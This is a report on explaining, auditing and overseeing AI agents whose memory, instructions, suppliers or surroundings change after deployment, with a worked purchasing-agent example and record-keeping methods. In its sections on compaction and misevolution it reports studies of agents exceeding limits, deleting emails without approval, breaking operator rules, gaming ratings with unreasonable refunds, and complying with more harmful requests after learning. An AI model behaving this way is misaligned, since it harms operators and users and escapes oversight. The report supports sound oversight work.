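# Explaining and overseeing AI systems that change after deployment and interact with other systems

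## How these systems differ from versioned software

*Versioned software* is software whose behaviour should change only when somebody releases an identified new version. Most organisations run their software this way, and they test and approve each version before release. Many AI systems don't follow this pattern. Their operators retrain them on new data, they carry stored notes from one case into the next, suppliers replace the underlying model, and the other programs they exchange messages with also change. Anyone who runs, supervises or audits such a system may therefore be relying on a test or explanation of a system that has since changed.

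The *system state* is everything that determines how the system behaves at a given moment: the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), its instructions, memory, tools, settings and connections. The *baseline* is the approved and tested state that people compare later states with.

### What a test of versioned software assumes

The assumptions about versioned software are unusually explicit in financial auditing. Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, *AS 2201*, allows an auditor to test an automated control, such as a program that matches invoices to orders, and rely on that test in later years. The auditor may conclude that the program still works without testing it again if it has not changed since the test and the company's general controls over program changes, access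 and computer operations are effective.

The shortcut rests on four assumptions. First, the auditor can match the control to a defined program. Second, the auditor knows what changes have been made to that program and can confirm them with a report of compilation dates. Third, the control behaves the same way each time, because a fully automated control is not subject to a clerk's occasional lapses. Fourth, a test result holds until the next release.

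A hypothetical company uses a purchasing agent. An *agent* is an AI system, often built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps. This one reads a request for forty staplers, searches an online marketplace, compares offers and places an order within a spending limit. The company rents the language model from a supplier and adds its own instructions, a memory of past orders, and tools for searching and paying. It tested the agent in March and approved it.

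A company can name the model it uses but does not hold a copy, so it cannot be sure exactly which model it is running. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had language models choose from eight products displayed in two rows in a mock shop. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and a bias towards the bottom row became a bias towards the top row. A customer would have needed a record of the exact model name to notice the switch, because "Gemini 2.5 Flash" describes both versions.

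The list of changes can be incomplete even when the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Its maker, Anthropic, traced the complaints to three changes: a different default for how much reasoning the model does, a fault in the handling of idle sessions, and a new instruction to be less wordy. The models themselves were not to blame, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce it.

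Repeatability fails for a more basic reason. A language model normally picks each word at random from weighted candidates, so the same request can lead an agent to place different orders, and researchers have to repeat their trials. *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)*, a study of buyer and seller agents bargaining over supply contracts, runs each of 16 conditions 15 times on each of nine models, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Repeated trials produce a rate rather than a single pass or fail. Allouah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products in about 9% of trials when the price gap was small. Newer models did better.

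Finally, a test result can become outdated without any new release. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to rewrite a product description. A single rewrite raised the product's share significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. In the invented company, a rewrite like this could lead the purchasing agent to buy different staplers, even though the agent itself hadn't changed and would still pass the March test.

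### Locked, adaptive and continually learning systems

Medical-device regulation has a fairly settled vocabulary for software that learns. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), distinguishes three arrangements. A *locked model* is one whose parameters nobody alters after approval. (The definition the paper cites also requires the same result every time for the same input, so a language model that samples its words doesn't meet it even with frozen parameters.) An *adaptive model* changes after deployment in distinct steps, each of which yields a new version that someone can test. A *continually learning system* updates itself from the stream of cases it meets, with no distinct release. The paper counts adaptive models as a type of continual learning, but for a tester, whether there is a distinct release matters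 more than this classification.

A locked model can be part of a system that keeps learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model systems now accumulate what they learn outside the parameters, in memory, libraries of reusable skills, and "protocols" such as standing instructions and rule files. The paper counts a change as learning if it persists. A stored note that alters later answers therefore counts, but a long calculation for one query does not, because it leaves the system as it was. By that criterion, the purchasing agent learns with every order it remembers, although its parameters never change.

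Its results can also change for reasons outside it. The inputs may change, as when the company opens a laboratory and staff start to request glassware. Or the systems with which it exchanges information may change, as when sellers rewrite their listings. Burgon and colleagues offer a way to separate a change in the model from a change in the data. Write S(M | D) for the performance of model M on dataset D. Then:

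- learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)
- potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

A monitoring report would show the change in score from the old model on old data to the new model on new data. This change equals learning minus potential. In the paper's toy example, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in two scenarios. In the first, the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, so learning is zero and the score rose only because the new data were easier. In the second, the old model would still have scored 0.6 on the new data, so the whole gain came from the update.

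The calculation needs the old model, both datasets and a way to score the answers. It does not account for other parties reacting to the new model. If sellers tune their listings to a new purchasing agent, rerunning the old agent on today's listings measures how well it handles text written for the new one.

### Explanation, oversight, audit and control

An explanation can be local, covering one decision (such as why a model chose a particular stapler), or global, covering the whole model (such as how much price generally affects its choices). *Feature attribution* assigns a score to each input for how much it contributed to an output. LIME, a common method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP, another method, comes from game theory. It measures how much the output changes when a feature joins each possible subset of the other features, and averages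 those changes. *Mechanistic interpretability* looks for the circuits inside a model that produce a behaviour.

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reserves interpretability for insight into internal mechanisms, which developers and auditors need, and explainability for reasons that a user can follow. A third term, *explanation fidelity*, is the degree to which the factors an explanation names actually drive the model's output, and it can be very low even when the explanation is fluent.

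*Oversight* is the continuing supervision of a running system by people with the information and authority to step in. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of those who run the system. Its conclusions apply to a particular date; under AS 2201, for example, the auditor gives an opinion as of a point in time. Accountants use *control* for any procedure that prevents or detects errors, while in AI it usually means the ability to restrict, stop or reverse what a system does.

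### The argument for explaining whole systems

Most explanation methods were developed for models that turn one input into one output. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that agents that plan, call tools and pass work to one another need methods that explain the whole system instead.

Zhu and colleagues use SHAP as their worked example, applying it to the parts of an agent instead of the inputs of a model. SHAP needs a meaningful result for every subset of parts, but an agent without the part that reads the page does nothing. If a hypothetical agent has three parts (reading, choosing and paying) and succeeds only when all three work, SHAP gives each part exactly one third of the credit, regardless of which one is fragile. They go a little far in treating interaction between parts as a breach of SHAP's assumptions, since the underlying game theory allows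 for it, but the equal split is still useless for finding a fault.

The weightier part of Zhu and colleagues' argument is that explanations of a system's parts do not add up to an explanation of the whole. An investigator of a failed run may have a heat map from the image-reading part, attention weights from the language model and a log of tool calls. These have no common scale, so the investigator cannot use them to tell whether a misread image or a badly chosen tool did more harm. An error can also cause a failure several steps later. In the paper's example, a misreading at step *t* constrains the reasoning at *t*+2, affects the choice of tool at *t*+4 and leads to a failure at *t*+7, where a local explanation may show only an action that followed sensibly from a false premise. In production, many requests run at once, so the investigator must first work out which records belong to the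 one that failed. Zhu and colleagues want tools that trace causes through a run, and they would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They concede that existing methods still work on single components, such as the part that interprets images.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), most of them at the same Toronto institute, report a small one in *From Features to Actions*. They first applied attribution to conventional classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts. The ranking of influential words was more stable under small disturbances for a simple model (a rank correlation of 0.86) than for a neural network (0.61). They then took an agent's runs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and had a language model check each *trace*, the ordered record of the agent's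 inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs, for six kinds of fault. It flagged the agent as losing track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Finally, they trained a simple model to predict success from the six faults and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults by overall importance but could not show where any particular run had gone wrong.

This support is weaker than it looks. SHAP received only six yes-or-no flags per run and no data on individual steps, so it could not have identified a step. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the same paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. A single model judge supplied all the labels. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a summary over many runs helps to set priorities, but diagnosing one failure requires the trace of that run.

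### The case for ordinary software practice

Changes in data, settings, inputs and suppliers can affect ordinary software too, and auditors know this. The auditing standard AS 2201 addresses such changes in provisions that have nothing to do with machine learning. It warns that an automated interest calculation depends on its table of rates, and that a control designed for positive amounts stops working once someone posts credits to the file. It tells auditors to renew the baseline after a time and to ask what has changed at an outside service provider since the provider's last audit report.

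Most deployed language models have fixed parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust them in large steps before deployment, and that praise from a user during a chat does not alter them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that AI companies throw away what their models could learn in use. He also presents the opposing view that such learning may be unnecessary if a model can hold months of work in its context (the text it can take into account at once). Companies also have a commercial reason to keep parameters fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's architect Gabe Goodhart calls static weights a basis of trust and warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. In terms of their parameters, these models are therefore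 locked or adaptive, and their developers issue them in versions.

An operator can record the remaining parts of the system, which are its instructions, memory, tools and settings. Saving the full system state whenever it changes produces a series of versions, each of which can serve as a baseline. The Claude Code episode fits this view fairly well. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests missed the faults because staff used different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to catch a 3% drop in quality. The remedies, all familiar to release engineers, were more staff on the public build, wider tests for every change to the standing instructions, gradual rollouts and stricter versioning. The tools that Zhu and colleagues call for, which would follow a request through many components, also have a precedent, since operators of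 large web services already tag each request and trace it from one service to the next.

However, recording the state takes fewer resources than testing it. Suppose the hypothetical purchasing agent handles 400 orders a day and writes to its memory after each, creating 400 versions. If the acceptance test has 100 requests, each repeated 15 times, testing every version would take 600,000 runs a day. An operator can also save only the state it holds, which excludes a rented model's parameters and everything the seller holds.

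### Differences of kind and of degree

Much of the difference between these systems and versioned software is one of degree. More parts change, they change more often, and more of them belong to other parties. Random variation is also a difference of degree. Engineers have long repeated tests to deal with unreliable networks, and agents need even more repetition.

A continually learning system differs in kind from versioned software because it has no releases, but the operator can remove this difference. The operator could hold back new memory entries, test them as a batch each week and only then admit them. This would turn the continually learning system into an adaptive one, but it would learn more slowly. Versioned testing has no fixed version to test only when the operator lets the system write directly into its own working state.

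A programmer can, at least in principle, trace an altered line of code to the outputs it can affect. Nobody can do this with altered parameters, and the effects of changing a plain-English instruction are not much easier to trace. For example, an instruction to be less wordy lowered the quality of Claude Code's programming. Operators can therefore use a list of changes to decide when to test, but it gives them far less guidance on what to test for than it would with conventional software.

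Spam filters and trading programs have long dealt with counterparts that adapt, and versioning never solved the problem there either. Even a complete record of a purchasing agent's own state would not show how sellers will rewrite their listings next week.

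## Listing what can change without a release

Versioned software usually comes with release notes, but nobody writes them for an agent's memory or a seller's listings. The operator therefore has to list everything that could move the system away from its baseline. Each entry should state who or what can change the component, how often, and whether anyone is notified.

Two existing classifications help to make the list complete. The survey by Hou and colleagues covers the places where a system can keep what it learns, separating parameters from memory, skills and protocols. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes in the agent's surroundings by whether they affect the rules for valid actions, the location and names of resources, permissions, what is available, or the tools that can complete a job. The table applies both classifications to the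 hypothetical purchasing agent, with invented frequencies.

| Component | Who or what can change it | How often | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the company's own fraud filter | The data team, by retraining | Quarterly | The agent's owner |
| Supplier's model | The supplier | A few times a year | Customers who read the supplier's notices |
| Instructions | Purchasing staff, and the maker of the agent software | Monthly | Anyone who reads the edit log |
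| Memory | The agent, after each order | 400 times a day | Nobody |
| Learned skills and workflow | The agent, when it saves a procedure that worked | Weekly | Nobody |
| Summary of a long session | The summarising model | Several times per session | Nobody |
| Retrieval sources, such as the purchasing policy | The departments that own the documents | Daily | Nobody in purchasing |
| Tools for searching and paying | The marketplace | Irregularly | The company's developers, sometimes |
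| Permissions, such as the spending limit | Finance and IT administrators | When staff or budgets change | The person who asked for the change |
| Connected agents | The sellers | At any time | Nobody |

Ordinary change control is enough for the changes in several of these rows. The company can require a test before anyone retrains the fraud filter, edits the instructions or raises the spending limit, and it can keep dated copies of its policy documents. It cannot impose these controls on the marketplace, the sellers or the supplier.

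Suppliers commonly offer a model under both a dated name, which is fixed to one version, and a general name, which points to the current version. A company that uses the general name can receive a different model without changing its own system, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dated name is safer, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so it only gives the company more time to prepare for a switch. A dated name also may not fix the settings around the model, such as the default amount of reasoning that contributed to the Claude Code complaints. Repeating the same test questions can reveal some unannounced model changes.

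The inventory should list each rented model separately. An agent may use one model to choose its actions, another to summarise its history and a third to find relevant memories, and swapping any of them can change what the agent does.

### How memory changes an agent

Memory changes more often than anything else the company holds, and each new entry usually looks harmless. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe a cycle that many agents share:

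1. After a task, the system stores a record of the request and what the agent did.
2. When a new request arrives, the system searches for the stored requests that most resemble it.
3. It puts those records into the model's input as examples, and the model produces an output that resembles them.
4. The system stores the new request and output, which can then serve as an example for later requests.

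Xiong and colleagues tested this cycle on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records (2,392 tasks), one planned the path of a car (2,000) and one classified attacks on networked devices (1,200). The more closely a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. The researchers call this "experience following".

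Experience following helps when the old output was right. To measure the effect of wrong outputs, the team reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. When the system stored everything, the performance gap between the two runs widened as the tasks went on, because the agent copied old errors and the system then stored the copies.

### How a remark becomes a standing rule

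Suppose an employee of the invented company orders paper cups for a leaving party and adds that the cheapest will do, since they are going in the bin. The memory software shortens this to the note "prefers the cheapest option". Two weeks later the employee asks for safety goggles for the new laboratory. The system retrieves the note, and the agent buys the cheapest goggles, which fog up. The system stores the purchase as a completed order. When someone next asks for laboratory equipment, the goggles order is a closer match than the cups order, so the agent follows it and would buy the cheapest option even if the original note had been deleted.

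In this example, nobody edited an instruction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system keeps a strategy that worked but drops the conditions that made it appropriate.

Experimental evidence supports the first half of the example. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent has to fill in the settings of a professional tool. They gave the agent either neutral memories about the user's private life or memories showing a trait irrelevant to the task, such as thrift or impatience. Across eight models, agents with neutral memories changed 5% to 12% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 38% to 83% for those with memories showing a trait. The effect persisted with three widely used memory programs, which often removed the personal context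 and stored a preference as a general directive.

Dabas and colleagues also had a language model scan 6,062 publicly listed tools. It flagged 608 as having settings that such memories could influence, though this doesn't mean that those tools go wrong in use. The team then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If the rate for unflagged tools held across all of them, more than 300 would be susceptible, so a clean scan is weak reassurance that a tool won't drift.

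These are worst-case figures, because an automated process had rewritten the scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible. The paper does not estimate how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "economy" in both a travel memory and a tool setting. When the team exchanged memories between scenarios to remove the overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. For the inventory, the practical step is to mark every tool setting that trades cost, speed or convenience against safety, and to fix its value outside the agent where possible.

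### Rules that disappear from summaries

When a session grows too long for the model's context, agent software replaces the older parts with a short summary. Developers call this compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules from early in a session survive compaction.

Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or a $100 limit on purchases. Routine work follows, the software compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call has the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine of these tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions, but only 189 per condition. With the rule still in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models took the forbidden action in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when nobody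 had stated a rule.

Individual models' results ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Models are trained to refuse many requests that violate general safety norms, whether or not the rule is in their context, but that training doesn't cover a rule such as a company's own spending limit.

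The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. In a smaller test with 15 sessions per pairing, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek's model. If a company replaces only its summariser, its agent could therefore start breaking rules it had reliably followed.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the operator puts a rule. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, the operator's fixed instructions, because the software did not summarize that message. When the same rules were in a memory entry, violations rose by 45 points. Chen's remedy is to reinsert each rule word for word after every compaction. This "pinning" brought violations back to 0% in the main test and added about 47 tokens (word fragments) to the text, but it only works for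 rules that someone can quote.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also reports that agents exceeded their limits in 0% of runs when the summary kept the constraints and in 87% when it omitted them. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent clearing an inbox deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user restated the constraint, the number fell only to 13, so repeating a rule may work less well outside Chen's tasks.

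The evidence from coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents violated 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped and 26 of 137 that it had preserved, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Another 24 dropped rules never became relevant again. Chen's sessions always end with a forbidden request, so they measure the harm when a lost rule is needed but give little evidence of how often one is needed.

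### Memories that go out of date

A stored record can become wrong when the environment changes, even if no one edits the record. Huang and colleagues built 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema booking office and a medical appointments system, and gave agents 352 tasks in sequence. Between tasks, they made 26 unannounced changes to the workplaces, each of which made some of the agent's knowledge outdated and left the rest valid. Limits on tool use stopped the agents from rediscovering everything for each task. Twenty models ran every sequence twice, once keeping their notes and once with the notes wiped between tasks.

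The results are a good argument for keeping memory. The best performer, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 81 out of 100 with its notes and 26 without them. But on the tasks where a change first took effect, it scored 50 with notes.

Huang and colleagues also examined the agents' notes and found that no model had recorded more than 38% of the required updates after the first affected task. In 487 cases where an agent had held the right information before the change, the agents were much better at keeping valid entries than at correcting outdated ones. The share of replacement information in their notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth, while the share of still-valid information stayed between 88% and 91%. Some of the delay was unavoidable because certain tasks did not expose the new information. GPT-6 Astra graded the notes and was also one of the 20 models, so the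 rankings call for some caution.

Operators can't rely on extra activity as a sign that an agent is correcting its notes. GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls on the first affected task than on the three tasks before it, but it made slightly fewer attempts to edit its memory and skills.

Recovery also depended on the type of change. By the fourth affected task, the benefit of memory was almost back to its earlier level when resources had been moved or renamed, but was still 8.7 points lower when the usable tools had changed. This comparison is rough because it is between different workplaces, but it suggests that someone should check the agent's saved procedures when notified that a tool has changed.

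### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a broader problem than the mistaken purchases, lost rules and stale notes described so far. They call it "misevolution": an agent becomes less safe as it improves itself at its task, even without an attacker. They found examples in parameters, memory, tools and workflows.

In the memory experiment, a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B drew general strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

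The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the check at round 60, its rate of unsafe answers had jumped, and its logs showed that it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

An agent's workflow, meaning the order of its steps and how it combines their results, belongs in the inventory for the same reason. Shao and colleagues used a program to tune a workflow for coding performance over 20 rounds. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model did not change. The tuned workflow produced three answers and selected one, which was sometimes a more detailed answer that was also more harmful.

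Experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from benign tasks only, then gave them harmful requests from three safety tests. On all three tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests than it had without the experience. On a web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether longer input was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate was 38%. In the cases they read where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, the stored records mostly described how to carry out a task and contained little about when to stop.

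*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work on misevolution compared average results before and after learning, without showing that a particular update caused a particular failure. The criticism is fair for most of Shao and colleagues' figures, although the refund log shows a plausible cause. Zhao and colleagues' control shows that the content of the experience matters, but not which record was responsible in each case.

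### Selective storing and deleting

Much of this harm arises in systems that store everything the agent does, but operators can choose a different policy. Xiong and colleagues compared several storage policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Storage policy | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
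| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store what passes a strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict check, and delete records that led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, and the third did almost the same. A strict check on what they stored reversed this. Deleting records helped further and can also keep the memory small. A policy that removed only records that were both rarely used and unhelpful left the patient-records agent with 248 records instead of 1,012, at an accuracy of 42.9%.

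Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 percentage points from selective storing and deleting, compared with storing everything. The gain depends heavily on the checker. For the policy that combines both deletion criteria, the average gain is about 17 points with the strict check and 4.5 with the language model. When the language model decided which records had led to poor results, deletion reduced the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

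The strict check stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each output with a known correct answer. A company rarely has that answer when its agent places an order, but it often learns something later from returned goods and complaints. The invented company could hold back the record of the goggles order until the laboratory had used the goggles, and then discard it.

Relevance filters also have limits. Dabas and colleagues tested a filter that removed every misleading memory from their own scenarios, where private life and work were cleanly separate. On 50 harder cases, it discarded 39% of the relevant memories and kept 10% of the irrelevant ones. Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, storing examples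 of refusals also reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure safety, and the gains they found in task performance may not carry over to it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the records that made agents less safe came from harmless tasks, and a reviewer checking them one at a time for accuracy would have had little reason to reject them.

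## Recording decisions so they can be explained later

Two weeks after the invented company's purchasing agent orders the goggles, it has handled about 5,600 more requests and added to its memory after each one. Anyone who then asks the agent why it chose those goggles gets an answer from a system whose memory has changed since the order. To explain the order, the company needs records made at the time.

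### The minimum record

The table lists six items that the company should keep for each decision, with invented entries for the goggles order.

| Item | What to keep | Goggles order |
|---|---|---|
| System state | An identifier that leads to the exact instructions, memory, tools, settings and model | State 7c1e, with the model's dated name |
| Input | The request, and the full text that the model received | "Safety goggles for the new laboratory", plus the note "prefers the cheapest option" |
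| Messages | The text, the sender and the sender's version | An offer from a seller's agent, version unknown |
| Tool results | The complete response and its time | Eleven listings with prices, at 10:42 |
| Output | The action taken and any text produced | An order for 20 pairs of the cheapest goggles |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | None, because the order was below the spending limit |

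The input is the easiest item to record incorrectly. If the company saves only the employee's request, it loses the note about cheap options, which explains the purchase. The company should therefore save the input after the software has added retrieved memories and summaries. It should also save tool results in full, since a link to a listing opens the current version, which the seller may have changed.

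Sellers rarely have to disclose which version of an agent they run. Recording the version as "unknown" is still useful because an investigator can then see that the seller's agent may have changed without notice. The record of an approval should include the screen or summary that the approver saw, because a manager who approved "goggles, 20 pairs" did not approve the choice of the cheapest pair over ten others.

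Raza and colleagues propose a similar bundle for agents, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which includes a summary of the agent's plan, its tool inputs and outputs, and hashes of the evidence. Their survey does not test the packet in a working system. A plan summary makes a record quicker to read, but the company should also keep the original text because a summary can omit important details. Many agents also write out their reasoning, which is worth keeping even though it may not reflect what drove the decision.

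### Snapshots, differences and hashes

The state identifier is useful only if someone can recover the state it refers to. A *snapshot* is a complete copy of everything the operator holds. A *log of differences* contains only what has changed since the last snapshot. An engineer rebuilds a later state by loading the snapshot and applying the changes in order.

In a larger invented deployment, a lender uses an agent to collect applicants' documents and a scoring model to decide on loans. It makes 10,000 decisions a day, and each record takes 200 kB, roughly 33,000 words of plain text. The records therefore need 2 GB of storage a day, or 730 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

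The lender can save the agent's state in much less storage by recording changes between occasional full snapshots. Suppose the agent's memory and instructions take up 500 MB and it makes 10,000 decisions a day. Saving a full snapshot with every decision would take 5 TB a day. Saving one snapshot each night, plus a 2 kB entry for the change after each decision, would take only 520 MB. To recover the state before the 8,000th decision of the day, an engineer would load the previous night's snapshot and apply 7,999 changes. One missing entry could make every later state that day wrong, so the lender also needs a way to check the recovered state.

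A *cryptographic hash* provides this check. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice two different files never do. The lender can build its state identifier as follows:

1. Calculate a hash for each component, such as the instructions, the memory and the scoring model.
2. List the components with their hashes in a small file.
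3. Calculate the hash of that list and write it into every decision record.

If an engineer rebuilds the state correctly, the same calculation gives the identifier in the record. Components that haven't changed keep their hashes, so the lender needs to store each version only once. Ordinary software practice is enough for this. Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, identifies saved versions of a project in much the same way.

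Hashes can also reveal tampering. If each decision record includes the hash of the previous record, anyone who edits an old record breaks the chain from that point on. However, a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash. The lender can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. Even then, the chain can't show that a record was accurate when it was written.

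The lender cannot hash a rented language model, but it can keep the model's dated name, all the settings it sent, and any identifier the supplier returned with the response.

### Replaying a decision

With a snapshot and a decision record, an engineer can try to run the decision again. The engineer restores the state and supplies the recorded input. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the engineer returns the stored response instead of contacting the real service, which also prevents the replay from repeating actions such as placing an order.

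Replaying the lender's scoring model is usually easy because the lender holds the parameters, and the same application should give the same score apart from tiny rounding differences. Replaying an agent is harder, partly because a language model picks its words at random. An engineer can sometimes fix the starting point of the random number generator or set the model to always take the most likely word, but not every supplier allows this. Otherwise, the engineer can repeat the replay and report how often the agent makes the same choice. For example, if the agent bought the cheapest goggles in 70 of 100 replays, the purchase was typical of that state, but the replays do not reproduce the particular run that led to it.

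Even without the random choice, a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real machines keep many more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still occur because the order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the supplier processes together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

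Stored tool results work only while the replay follows the original path. If the agent searches for "lab goggles" instead of "safety goggles", the log has no result for that search. The engineer could query the live marketplace, but it would return current listings and prices. The same problem arises with the seller's agent, which the company can't restore to its earlier state. Once a supplier retires a rented model, nobody outside the supplier can replay its decisions.

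For these reasons, the record needs to be enough to explain a decision without replay. Replay is more useful for testing a suspicion. If an engineer removes the note about cheap options, runs the order 100 times and sees better goggles in most runs, that is fairly good evidence that the note mattered.

### Why an explanation must name the state

Suppose that in March the lender rejects an applicant with an income of 38,000 and explains that 42,000 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged. The applicant finds a better job and returns in October earning 42,500. By then the lender has retrained the scoring model and the threshold has moved to 45,000, so the lender rejects the applicant again.

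The March explanation was correct only for the model in use at the time. If the lender did not record which model that was, its staff cannot tell whether the explanation was wrong, the application contained an error or the model had changed. If the lender kept the old model and both applications, staff can run the October application through the old model. The old model approves it and the new one rejects it, so the retraining changed the decision.

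The record shows what happened, but the applicant still has no loan. The lender could have dated its advice and warned that the threshold might change. It could also promise to judge returning applicants by the old threshold for a fixed period, such as nine months. It would then have to keep the old model working and make some loans that its newer model rates as too risky.

### How well old explanations describe a retrained model

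In the lender's case, one number changed, but most models use many factors, and retraining may slightly alter the influence of all of them. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used a public dataset of transactions with 376 features to measure how well an older model's explanations described retrained versions of it.

Ozechi sorted the transactions by time. He trained one fraud detector on the earliest 60% (354,324 transactions) and never changed it. He divided the rest into four periods of 59,054 transactions and trained another detector for each. All five were isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random. A detector rates a transaction as more suspicious when fewer splits separate it from the others. ExIFFI, an explanation method, follows a transaction through the splits and scores a feature higher when its split separates the transaction from more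 of the others.

Between 54% and 70% of the features were distributed differently in the later periods than in training. This is *input drift*, a change in the kinds of cases a system receives (here, transactions) while the relation between a case and its correct answer stays the same. Two statistical tests found no sign of *concept drift*, a change in that relation, which here would mean a change in the signs of fraud.

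To measure explanation fidelity, Ozechi took the five features that an explanation ranked highest and replaced their values with the medians from the training period. He then scored the altered transaction again:

fidelity = |new score − original score| ÷ original score

The table gives the average change in the retrained detector's score for each set of features he replaced. A larger change means the named features had more influence on the score. For comparison, he also replaced five features picked at random.

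| Period | Retrained detector's own top five | Fixed detector's top five | Five random features | Old explanation relative to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 72% |

The older explanations still identified influential features, which had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random ones. But they were roughly a quarter less faithful than explanations from the retrained detector. This gap did not grow over the four periods. Ozechi recommends producing new explanations after every update and using the old ones only as a rough guide.

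Fidelity also fell when the fixed detector was used to explain its own decisions, from 0.035 in the first period to 0.032 in the fourth, a drop of 9%. The four retrained detectors lost between 4% and 11% over the same periods. The ranking of features stayed fairly stable throughout, so an operator who checked only whether the same features kept appearing would have missed the decline.

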